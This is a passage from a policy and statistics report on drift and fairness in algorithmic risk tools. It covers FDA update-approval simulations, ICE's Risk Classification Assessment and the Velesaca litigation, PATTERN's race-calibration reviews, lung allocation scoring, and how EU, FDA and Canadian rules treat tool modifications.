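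A lender that accepted every update that showed no statistically significant increase in the gap would have even less protection. With rates near 20%, detecting a one-point increase takes about 50,000 cases per group per version, so most harmful updates of that size would pass.

Drug regulators require the manufacturer in a noninferiority trial to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a fixed margin. But if each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, quality can still decline step by step, which medical statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, investigated whether the same thing could happen to medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a plan approved in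 advance.

Researchers simulated models that diagnose a condition and measured each model's sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it clears). A new version was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

Feng and colleagues compared several policies for approving updates. Some tested each proposed update only against the latest approved version, and others only against the original. The team's own policies required a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, testing it against the oldest first and stopping as soon as it failed.

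Their stricter policy also limits the errors that build up over many tests. Ten tests that each have a 5% chance of approving a bad update have a 40% chance of approving at least one, if the tests are independent. The policy therefore has an error budget, which keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses some of the budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. A looser version also adds to the budget whenever an update proves clearly better than the last benchmark.

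In one simulation, a manufacturer proposed models that got slightly worse over 200 rounds. Each proposal lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure fell. In another, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives average sensitivity over 50 runs. The results for specificity were almost identical.

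| Approval policy | Declining proposals: final sensitivity | Rising and falling proposals: final sensitivity | Rising and falling proposals: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 76.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 79.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 76.6% |
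| Compare with all approved versions, strict error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

In the first simulation, comparing each proposed update with the latest version let sensitivity fall by 7 points after about nine approved updates. Comparing with the original version prevented that, but worked badly when the tool had improved, because almost any update could beat the original. That policy approved 42 updates, many of them worse than the versions they replaced.

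The same problem applies to a fairness gap. Suppose a gap starts at 8 points, two updates cut it to 4, and the next five each add a point, for a final gap of 9. If the tolerance is one point, every update would pass a comparison with the original. Comparing each update with all earlier versions would block any that raised the gap above 5.

An individual edit can also look different depending on which earlier version it is compared with. In the RCA, living with immediate family took 1 point off a person's flight risk score in 2012, 3 points in 2014 and 1 point again in 2015. The 2015 edit was harsh compared with the 2014 rule, but it only restored the 2012 value.

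Strict approval delays good updates. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues where every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, average sensitivity was 75.3% under the strict policy, 77.1% under a policy that compared proposals with the latest version, and 79.0% under one that approved everything. They concede that their policies can't limit errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

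These simulations measure accuracy across all patients. Feng and colleagues point out that a policy could set separate requirements for each subgroup. That would protect every group from a large decline, but the gap between groups could still widen if an update helped only one of them.

The strict policy also depends on a fairly stable population. In a simulation where population changes kept reversing which model was better, the policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies how to control errors when the population changes.

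### Fairness drift in clinical models

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes differently in different groups. The study of veterans' surgery by Davis and colleagues helps separate the causes of this drift because it was retrospective. No surgeon saw the predictions, so surgeons' reactions to the predictions could not have affected the results. Any drift in the copy of the model that the researchers did not update came from changes in the patients, their care or the data.

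Over ten years, the researchers' monitoring system recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The effect on fairness depended on the model and the measure.

| Model and gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to about its original size |
| Mortality: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
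| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and white patients | Widened | Still widened |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |

In the bottom row, the calibration gap between men and women was larger with updates than without them. Without updates, the gap narrowed only because predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed about as accurate. Recalibration helped men more, probably because they made up 91% of the cases. An auditor who looked only at the gap would prefer the version that was worse for men and no better for women, so auditors also need to check the results for each group.

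Overall accuracy can also mislead. Updating the readmission model restored its accuracy but lowered its sensitivity below the starting level. The updated model therefore missed a larger share of the patients who would return to hospital than the original had.

Davis and colleagues had data on 1.7 million operations, but only about 3,700 per quarter were on women, and they had enough data to compare only Black and white patients by race. They also tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual. The study therefore can't establish how often updates help or hurt fairness.

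In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) question whether comparing error rates is enough. They examine UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections that doctors already use. A revision intended to make it fairer across racial groups brought the groups' true positive rates closer together. Anderson and colleagues argue that the consequences for patients matter at least as much, so they model the testing and treatment decisions that follow from a prediction. A missed infection and an unnecessary treatment do different amounts of harm, and a gap in error rates doesn't measure that difference.

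### What it took to get the RCA's rules

All of these methods require records. Early freedom of information requests to ICE produced one- or two-page printouts for individual people. The printouts showed each person's risk level and the tool's recommendation, but not how the tool had calculated either.

In autumn 2014, Evans, Koulish and three colleagues filed five more requests about the scoring rules, the check for mandatory detention, special vulnerabilities and individual results. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it had "no records responsive" to the requests about the risk scores and mandatory detention. The department had already described the tool to Congress and was using it across the country.

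The researchers sued in February 2016 with free legal help. The two sides signed a settlement on January 19, 2017, the day before President Trump took office, because the researchers feared that a new administration would delay or renegotiate it. The researchers still had to challenge the department over documents it had agreed to release. Getting the scoring method took four years, and the whole process took more than six.

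The department eventually released the rules and their changes over time, staff memos, training materials, summary results for 1.4 million assessments, and detailed records of 2,500. Evans and Koulish put the rules, including a spreadsheet of the values behind each risk level and recommendation, in a public archive. With these and the detailed records, an outsider could apply many of the RCA's revisions to past cases, although older cases may lack facts that later versions needed.

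The records are much less useful for judging whether the revisions were justified or fair, because they include no evidence validating the factors and weights. The settlement required the department to certify that it had released everything it had on certain subjects, so a missing document on one of those subjects would mean none existed. Evans and Koulish list three of these subjects: guidance on overrides, instructions for entering crimes that trigger mandatory detention, and communication about vulnerable people. Validation is not among the three, so the missing evidence might still exist.

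The lack of demographic information in the ICE data that Hausman used also rules out comparisons by race or nationality.

### What PATTERN's published reviews found

The law that created PATTERN requires the Justice Department to review the tool every year and publish the results. The reviews list the points for each factor and the cut-offs, so readers can see what changed. For example, the December 2021 review proposed a low general risk range of 12 to 32 points for men, but the version adopted in April 2022 used a range of 6 to 39. A man with 35 points would therefore have been medium risk under the proposal but was low risk under the adopted version.

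Publication also exposed mistakes. The printed scoring sheets gave women up to 20 points for criminal history on the violence scale, when the maximum should have been 10. The Bureau of Prisons corrected this and three other typing errors, and reassessed 1,745 people whose risk levels had been wrong. The development data also counted people as having completed programmes they had only joined, though the National Institute of Justice says prison staff had been scoring those items correctly.

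The Bureau began using version 1.2 in January 2020, and the reviewers reported its faulty weights a year later. The Justice Department did not adopt the corrected weights until April 2022, because it wanted to consult outside experts and get the attorney general's approval first.

The reviews also test whether people of different races with the same score reoffend at the same rate. General reoffending means any new arrest, except most traffic offences, or a return to federal custody within three years. For men released in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, there was no significant difference between Black and white men with the same score. Among those released in 2016, Black men were about 2 points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, so the tool overpredicted their risk. The difference was 3 points for men released in 2017 and 6.6 points for those released in 2019, according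 to the National Institute of Justice. For Black women, the difference grew from 6.9 points in 2018 to 7.9 in 2019.

Neither an update nor users' responses can explain this trend. The reviewers scored everyone in the samples with the points from version 1.3, and all of them had left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020. That leaves changes in the people released, their behaviour or how police arrested them. The Institute suggests that changing arrest rates may have contributed, but notes that the tool already overpredicted Black women's risk in the data used to develop it. The reviewers also repeated their test on the original version 1.2 data and got similar results, so the correction had not caused the problem.

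The tool also underestimated the risk of some groups. Among men released in 2019, Native Americans were 12.5 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and more than half of the Native American men in the tool's lower-risk group reoffended. On the separate scale for violent crime, Black men were about 5 points more likely to be arrested again than white men with the same score. The Bureau uses whichever scale gives the higher risk level, so this underestimate does not offset the overprediction of Black men's general risk.

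PATTERN's overall ability to rank prisoners by risk stayed much the same throughout, so an agency that monitored only that measure would have missed the growing difference between Black and white men. Publishing results by race revealed the difference, but the 2024 report still describes it as the Institute's leading concern about the tool. The Bureau is trying to collect data on new convictions, which might reduce the problem if differences in arrests are part of the cause.

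Data on the next group due for review, people released between October 2019 and September 2020, will be harder to interpret. This group is the first to include prisoners who could earn extra time credits because of their PATTERN scores. The pandemic also changed whom the Bureau released early, and the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 may together have changed whom the police arrested.

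## Undoing a shift, and rules on who may change a tool

To try to reverse a harmful shift, an agency can restore the old rule, remove the shifted version's influence from its training data, change its users' habits, or reopen the decisions they have already made. Restoring the rule is usually easy, but it does none of the other three.

To restore a rule, an agency needs a saved copy and the authority to use it. OpenAI took about a day to bring back the previous version of GPT-4o. A court that still has its old points, cut-offs and decision table could restore its earlier tool overnight.

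A retrained model can drift back after the agency restores it. If its users still hold the views that shifted the score, each round of retraining will move it back towards those views.

To prevent this, the agency would have to identify the records made by people who had seen the shifted scores and retrain without them. That would also remove real information. If the court had started sending text reminders during the same period, the agency would be deleting the evidence that people now miss fewer hearings. In the hospital simulation by Adam and colleagues, the best remedy for false records of deaths also discarded true ones. And if users would give the shifted score even without the tool's help, their new decisions will soon replace the deleted records with similar ones.

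An agency can reload an earlier version of the tool, but its users' habits are harder to change. Some users will have agreed with the shifted tool all along. Others may have started work after the change and never seen the tool's earlier recommendations.

Past decisions are difficult to remedy because replay shows whose recommendation changed, but not whose outcome did. Suppose an update changed the recommendation for 100 people from release to detention, and officers would have detained 60 of them anyway. The update caused the other 40 detentions, but the records don't show which 40. The agency would have to reconsider all 100 cases, and could not give back the time people had already spent in custody.

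### The Velesaca lawsuit

A lawsuit in New York tested several of these remedies on the RCA. The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender organization, sued ICE in February 2020. Their clients included Jose Velesaca, an Ecuadorean living in New York with his family, whom ICE was holding without bond. The suit covered people whom ICE's New York field office had arrested and could legally release.

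The plaintiffs accused the office of adopting an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022), the office released about 47% of people rated low risk between 2013 and June 2017, and 4% from then until September 2019. ICE denied having such a policy.

Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction on March 31, 2020, and explained his reasons in May in *Velesaca v. Wolf*. He cited the early outbreak of COVID-19 as one reason for hearing the case quickly. He found it likely that the plaintiffs could prove a no-release policy existed, largely because detention had risen so sharply in 2017. According to *Velesaca v. Decker*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case, the government conceded that such a policy would conflict with immigration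 law and regulations, at least unless it first consulted the public. ICE had announced its 2017 changes to the RCA in an email to its field offices.

The injunction prohibited the New York office from using any policy or practice on release that was "more stringent or more onerous" than those in place before June 6, 2017. Hellerstein also ordered the office to apply the injunction to people it was holding on April 10, and to finish new custody decisions for them by June 5. He excluded people whose cases an immigration judge had already considered. He did not specifically order ICE to restore the old RCA.

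ICE asked Hellerstein to drop the comparison with 2017 and instead ban denying release without an individual decision. He refused. The 2017 date gave the court something to measure compliance against. Under ICE's proposal, an officer could comply by filling in a separate form for every person and still detain all of them.

In November 2020, an ICE official testified that the New York office had not tried to identify which practices had become stricter in 2017. The office had introduced a worksheet for recording reasons, but it had not changed how it made decisions and still consulted the 2017 version of the RCA. The plaintiffs' lawyers cited this testimony in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020), which asked the court to make the office return to the earlier version.

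The office's training had consisted of two sessions of about half an hour, and the officers who interviewed detainees did not have to attend. Nobody was assigned to review the completed worksheets. This is one side's account of the case, but the most important facts come from ICE's own witness.

### A settlement that left the tool unchanged

ICE opposed the request, and the two sides began settlement talks in 2021. Under the *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022), the New York office agreed to decide each covered case individually, normally within 48 hours of arrest, and not to adopt a blanket no-release policy. It also agreed to consider disabilities and people's ability to pay bond. ICE admitted no wrongdoing.

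The settlement required the office to tell officers that the RCA could recommend only detention or a decision by a supervisor. Officers had to remember that release and bond were "always available on a case-by-case basis". So the RCA still could not recommend release in March 2022, more than a year after President Biden took office. ICE responded by warning officers, but only in New York.

The plaintiffs' lawyers got much better data. For three years, ICE had to send them its worksheets every month and RCA data every quarter. The data included each person's risk scores, the recommendation, whether the officer and supervisor agreed with it, and the final decision. They also included gender, age and citizenship, which would allow comparisons that Hausman could not make with his.

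But ICE remained free to change the RCA. It had to tell the lawyers if a change removed one of the agreed data fields, but not if a change affected only the points, a cut-off or the decision table. For example, ICE could have doubled the points for a drug conviction without telling them, because the public safety score would still have been in the spreadsheet.

Three years later, the New York office was still releasing almost nobody. Newsday reported these figures from a ruling by Hellerstein in mid-2025:

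| Period | Released | Given bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | About 16% | About 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Less than 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Almost all of the last period fell under President Biden. His administration told ICE officers to focus on people it considered threats, so the mix of people arrested may partly explain the low rate, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* summarizes the plaintiffs' claim that the office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. The reported detention rate of 99.8% implies roughly 500 decisions.

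Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement and that the New York office "has not changed its policies or practices in any measurable way". The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that he ordered ICE to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a compliance plan. He also extended the monitoring by one day for every day ICE failed to comply.

### The RCA since the settlement

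ICE kept using the RCA nationally. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, the tool recommended detaining 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or 3%, according to HSToday's report on a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The inspectors checked a sample of 266 of these releases and found that officers had not sufficiently justified 190.

The inspectors were right to ask for better records, but a release against the tool's advice was not necessarily a mistake. The tool rated 11,608 of the 11,754 people a high flight risk and only 328 a high risk to public safety. If ICE was still using its 2017 points, someone could receive the high flight risk rating just for having entered the country without authorization. The inspectors recommended that ICE put one office in charge of the RCA and write a formal policy for using it, but neither step would establish whether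 the ratings were accurate.

There is no public sign that any administration has restored the release recommendation. By 2026 the RCA's recommendations mattered less, because the second Trump administration had adopted a much broader view of whom the law required it to detain. Under this view, most people who entered without authorization are ineligible for bond, however long they have lived in the United States.

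The RCA recommends detention whenever detention is mandatory, so restoring the release recommendation would make no difference for these people. The New York settlement would not help them either, because it covers only people ICE may legally release. Villagran (2026) reports in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* that hundreds of federal judges have ruled against the policy and that the Supreme Court may soon settle the question.

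### How much the old rule would change

Even where ICE may release people, restoring the release recommendation would have a limited effect. Koulish and Evans analysed 159,911 cases assessed under the February 2015 rule. In these, 6,907 people, or 4.3%, had low scores for both public safety and flight risk, the only combination that led to a release recommendation. Some of those people were probably subject to mandatory detention. Hausman found that officers overrode well over half of release recommendations before June 2017, so they would have released fewer than about 2% of people on the tool's advice.

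Restoring the whole 2015 rule would do more, because it would also send more cases to supervisors. If reversing the 2017 changes undid the full effect Hausman measured, ICE would again release people in only about 10% of decisions. The effect might be smaller now, because the New York office rarely released anyone even after a court told it to consider release.

The points would have to change along with the decision table. According to Belsher and colleagues, ICE appears to have extended the 14 points for recent unauthorized entry to everyone who had entered without inspection or whose date of entry was unknown. An example is a single woman without children who entered without authorization in December 2013, has no criminal record and has lived with her parents for four months. Living with immediate family is the only tie that lowers her flight risk score. The law does not require ICE to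 detain her, and her public safety risk is low under every version.

| Version | Flight risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −1, medium | Supervisor decides |
| January 2014 | −3, low | Release |
| February 2015 | 0 − 1 = −1, low | Release |
| June 2017 | 14 − 1 = 13, high | Detain or supervisor decides |
| June 2017 points with the 2015 decision table | 13, high | Supervisor decides |

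She would not get a release recommendation if ICE restored only the decision table. She would if it restored the complete 2015 rule, but someone who had entered a month later would still receive 14 points. The injunction's baseline of June 2017 was a sensible way to reverse the Trump administration's changes, but the version just before that date already contained the Obama administration's enforcement priorities. A court that wanted a tool based only on risk could not get one by choosing an earlier date, because even the 2012 version had no known evidence behind its points.

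Restoring release recommendations would still be worthwhile. An officer who detained the woman would again have to record an override and give a reason, which would make the decision easier to challenge. The recommendation might also give an officer who released her some protection from blame, as Albright suggests it does for judges.

Koulish and Evans propose limiting overrides of release recommendations and having senior officials examine each one closely. This would address officers' habits directly, but it would fail if the senior officials shared them. It also assumes that the recommendations are sound. Koulish and Evans suggest testing that with data from the pandemic, when the detained population fell from more than 50,000 to under 15,000. ICE could check how many of the people it would normally have detained missed hearings or committed crimes, although behaviour during the pandemic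 may not have been typical.

### A lung allocation score corrected in six months

The US system for allocating donor lungs corrected a fairness problem much faster. In March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets national rules for allocating organs, introduced a new score for ranking candidates. Of the 100 possible points, half are for medical urgency and expected survival after a transplant, and the rest are for factors such as age, blood type, height and distance from the donor.

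People with type O blood can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, but those lungs are compatible with every blood type, so type O candidates compete with everyone for the only lungs they can use. The old system partly protected them by offering lungs to nearby candidates with the donor's blood type before those with another compatible type. The new score replaced that priority with up to 5 extra points.

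The extra points for type O candidates turned out to be too few. As an invented example, suppose type O lungs become available, and before blood type is considered, a type A candidate has 31 points and a type O candidate has 30. The type A candidate ranks first if type O is worth half a point more than type A, but the type O candidate ranks first if it is worth 2 points more. A small error in one component can therefore repeatedly send type O lungs to candidates who could also accept lungs of another blood type.

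The network monitored transplant rates (transplants relative to the time candidates spent waiting) by blood type and found that the new score put type O candidates at a disadvantage. In September 2023, about six months after the launch, it introduced revised blood type points that favoured type O candidates more strongly.

The designers had set the points badly, so changing the points addressed the cause of this fault. User feedback did not cause it, since hospitals had not pushed the score away from type O candidates by rejecting its advice, and the network had not retrained it on their decisions. The case is therefore weak evidence about how to reverse a shift that users want.

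Two other conditions made the correction easier. The network had already decided that blood type should not leave a candidate at a serious disadvantage, so it had a goal to measure the results against. It could also see whether each candidate received a transplant or died waiting. ICE, by contrast, cannot observe whether the people it detains would have come to their hearings.

The score also has a more direct effect than the RCA's recommendations. Hospitals can refuse an offer of lungs, but the score largely determines the order in which they receive offers, so a change in the points immediately changes who is offered lungs first. But the revision could not help type O candidates who had died or become too ill for a transplant during those six months.

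### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

The network changed its score through a formal policy process, while ICE changed the RCA by email. Few laws specify exactly who may edit a scoring tool, but some require a new review after certain changes.

The EU's AI Act puts many scoring tools in a "high-risk" category, including those used in hiring, lending, public benefits, policing and immigration. Article 15 covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. This would apply to a hiring model that continuously learns from recruiters' choices, but it is less clear whether it applies to one that the developer retrains once a year and releases as a new version.

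A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the developer of a learning system planned and documented in advance do not count. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's legal duties.

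Moving a cut-off could qualify if it made the system less accurate or otherwise affected compliance. But the developer judges that first, and could have included a range of cut-offs in the original plan. A new decision table is even easier to miss, because an agency that keeps the table in a policy manual can change "medium risk" from a reason for release to a reason for detention without changing the software the developer assessed.

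The Act might not apply to the RCA, even if a European agency used it. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, and ICE officials set the RCA's points by hand. A statistical model retrained on the same officers' decisions would be more likely to fall under the Act, although either tool could produce the same shift.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. An amendment moved their start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

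### Approving medical updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying for permission each time. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans, and the agency published final guidance for AI software two years later.

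Under the guidance, a manufacturer should describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer might plan to use scans from new hospitals to retrain a model that detects strokes. The protocol would state where the data come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the model, and how well the new version must perform before release. If the new version fails the test, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

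This system covers retraining well and can also cover a cut-off that the manufacturer builds into the device. A change outside the plan needs a new FDA review if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. But the plan does not govern what a hospital does with the result. If managers raise the threshold for an urgent appointment from a score of 6 to 8, they have changed the decision table without changing the device.

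Small changes can also add up if the protocol compares each version only with the one before it. The FDA could prevent this by authorizing only plans that also compare new versions with the original. The FDA's system covers only medical devices, so it doesn't protect people assessed by courts, lenders or immigration officers.

### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to covering a tool like the RCA. It applies to federal agencies that use technology to make or support administrative decisions about people, whether the system uses hand-written rules or machine learning. Agencies have had to comply since April 2020. National security systems are exempt.

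Before using a system, an agency must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels based on how much it could affect people. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more human involvement in decisions. The agency must publish the assessment, test the system for bias before launch and monitor its outcomes afterwards. It must also review the assessment on a schedule and update it when the system's functionality or scope changes.

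Removing the option to recommend release would clearly change what a system does, so the agency would have to update its assessment. Smaller edits are harder to classify. An official could call lowering the high-risk cut-off from 12 points to 9 routine maintenance, and the agency itself decides whether the system's functionality has changed. The published assessment may not include the points or cut-offs, so outsiders may be unable to dispute that decision.

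The table shows how the three sets of rules would apply to changes like those that ICE and other institutions have made. Each column is for a tool within that law's subject area, so the FDA column concerns medical software.

| Change | EU AI Act | FDA change plan | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on users' decisions | Covered if the system keeps learning or the change is substantial | Covered by the plan or, if significant, a new review | Covered if functionality changes |
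| New cut-off in the software | Covered if unplanned and it affects compliance | Covered by the plan or, if significant, a new review | Unclear; the agency decides |
| New values for hand-set points | Probably not covered | Covered by the plan or, if significant, a new review | Unclear; the agency decides |
| New decision table in a policy manual | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered if the table counts as part of the system |
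| Users become harsher with the same tool | Not a modification, but monitoring might reveal it | Not a modification | Not a change to the system, but monitoring might reveal it |

Most of the gaps arise because the rules depend on how an edit is classified. A regulator could instead require a review whenever an edit changes the recommendation for more than, say, 1% of a fixed set of cases. Replay would give that percentage, and the same rule would apply to a change in a weight, a cut-off or a cell of the decision table. The regulator would also need to compare each version with the original, so that an agency could not avoid review by dividing a large change into small ones.

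The 1% threshold would have covered ICE's removal of release recommendations in June 2017 and the changes that sent far fewer cases to supervisors. A review might not have stopped these changes, but ICE would have had to explain them before they took effect. An edit that harmed a small group could still fall below a threshold based on all cases, so each group would also need its own threshold.
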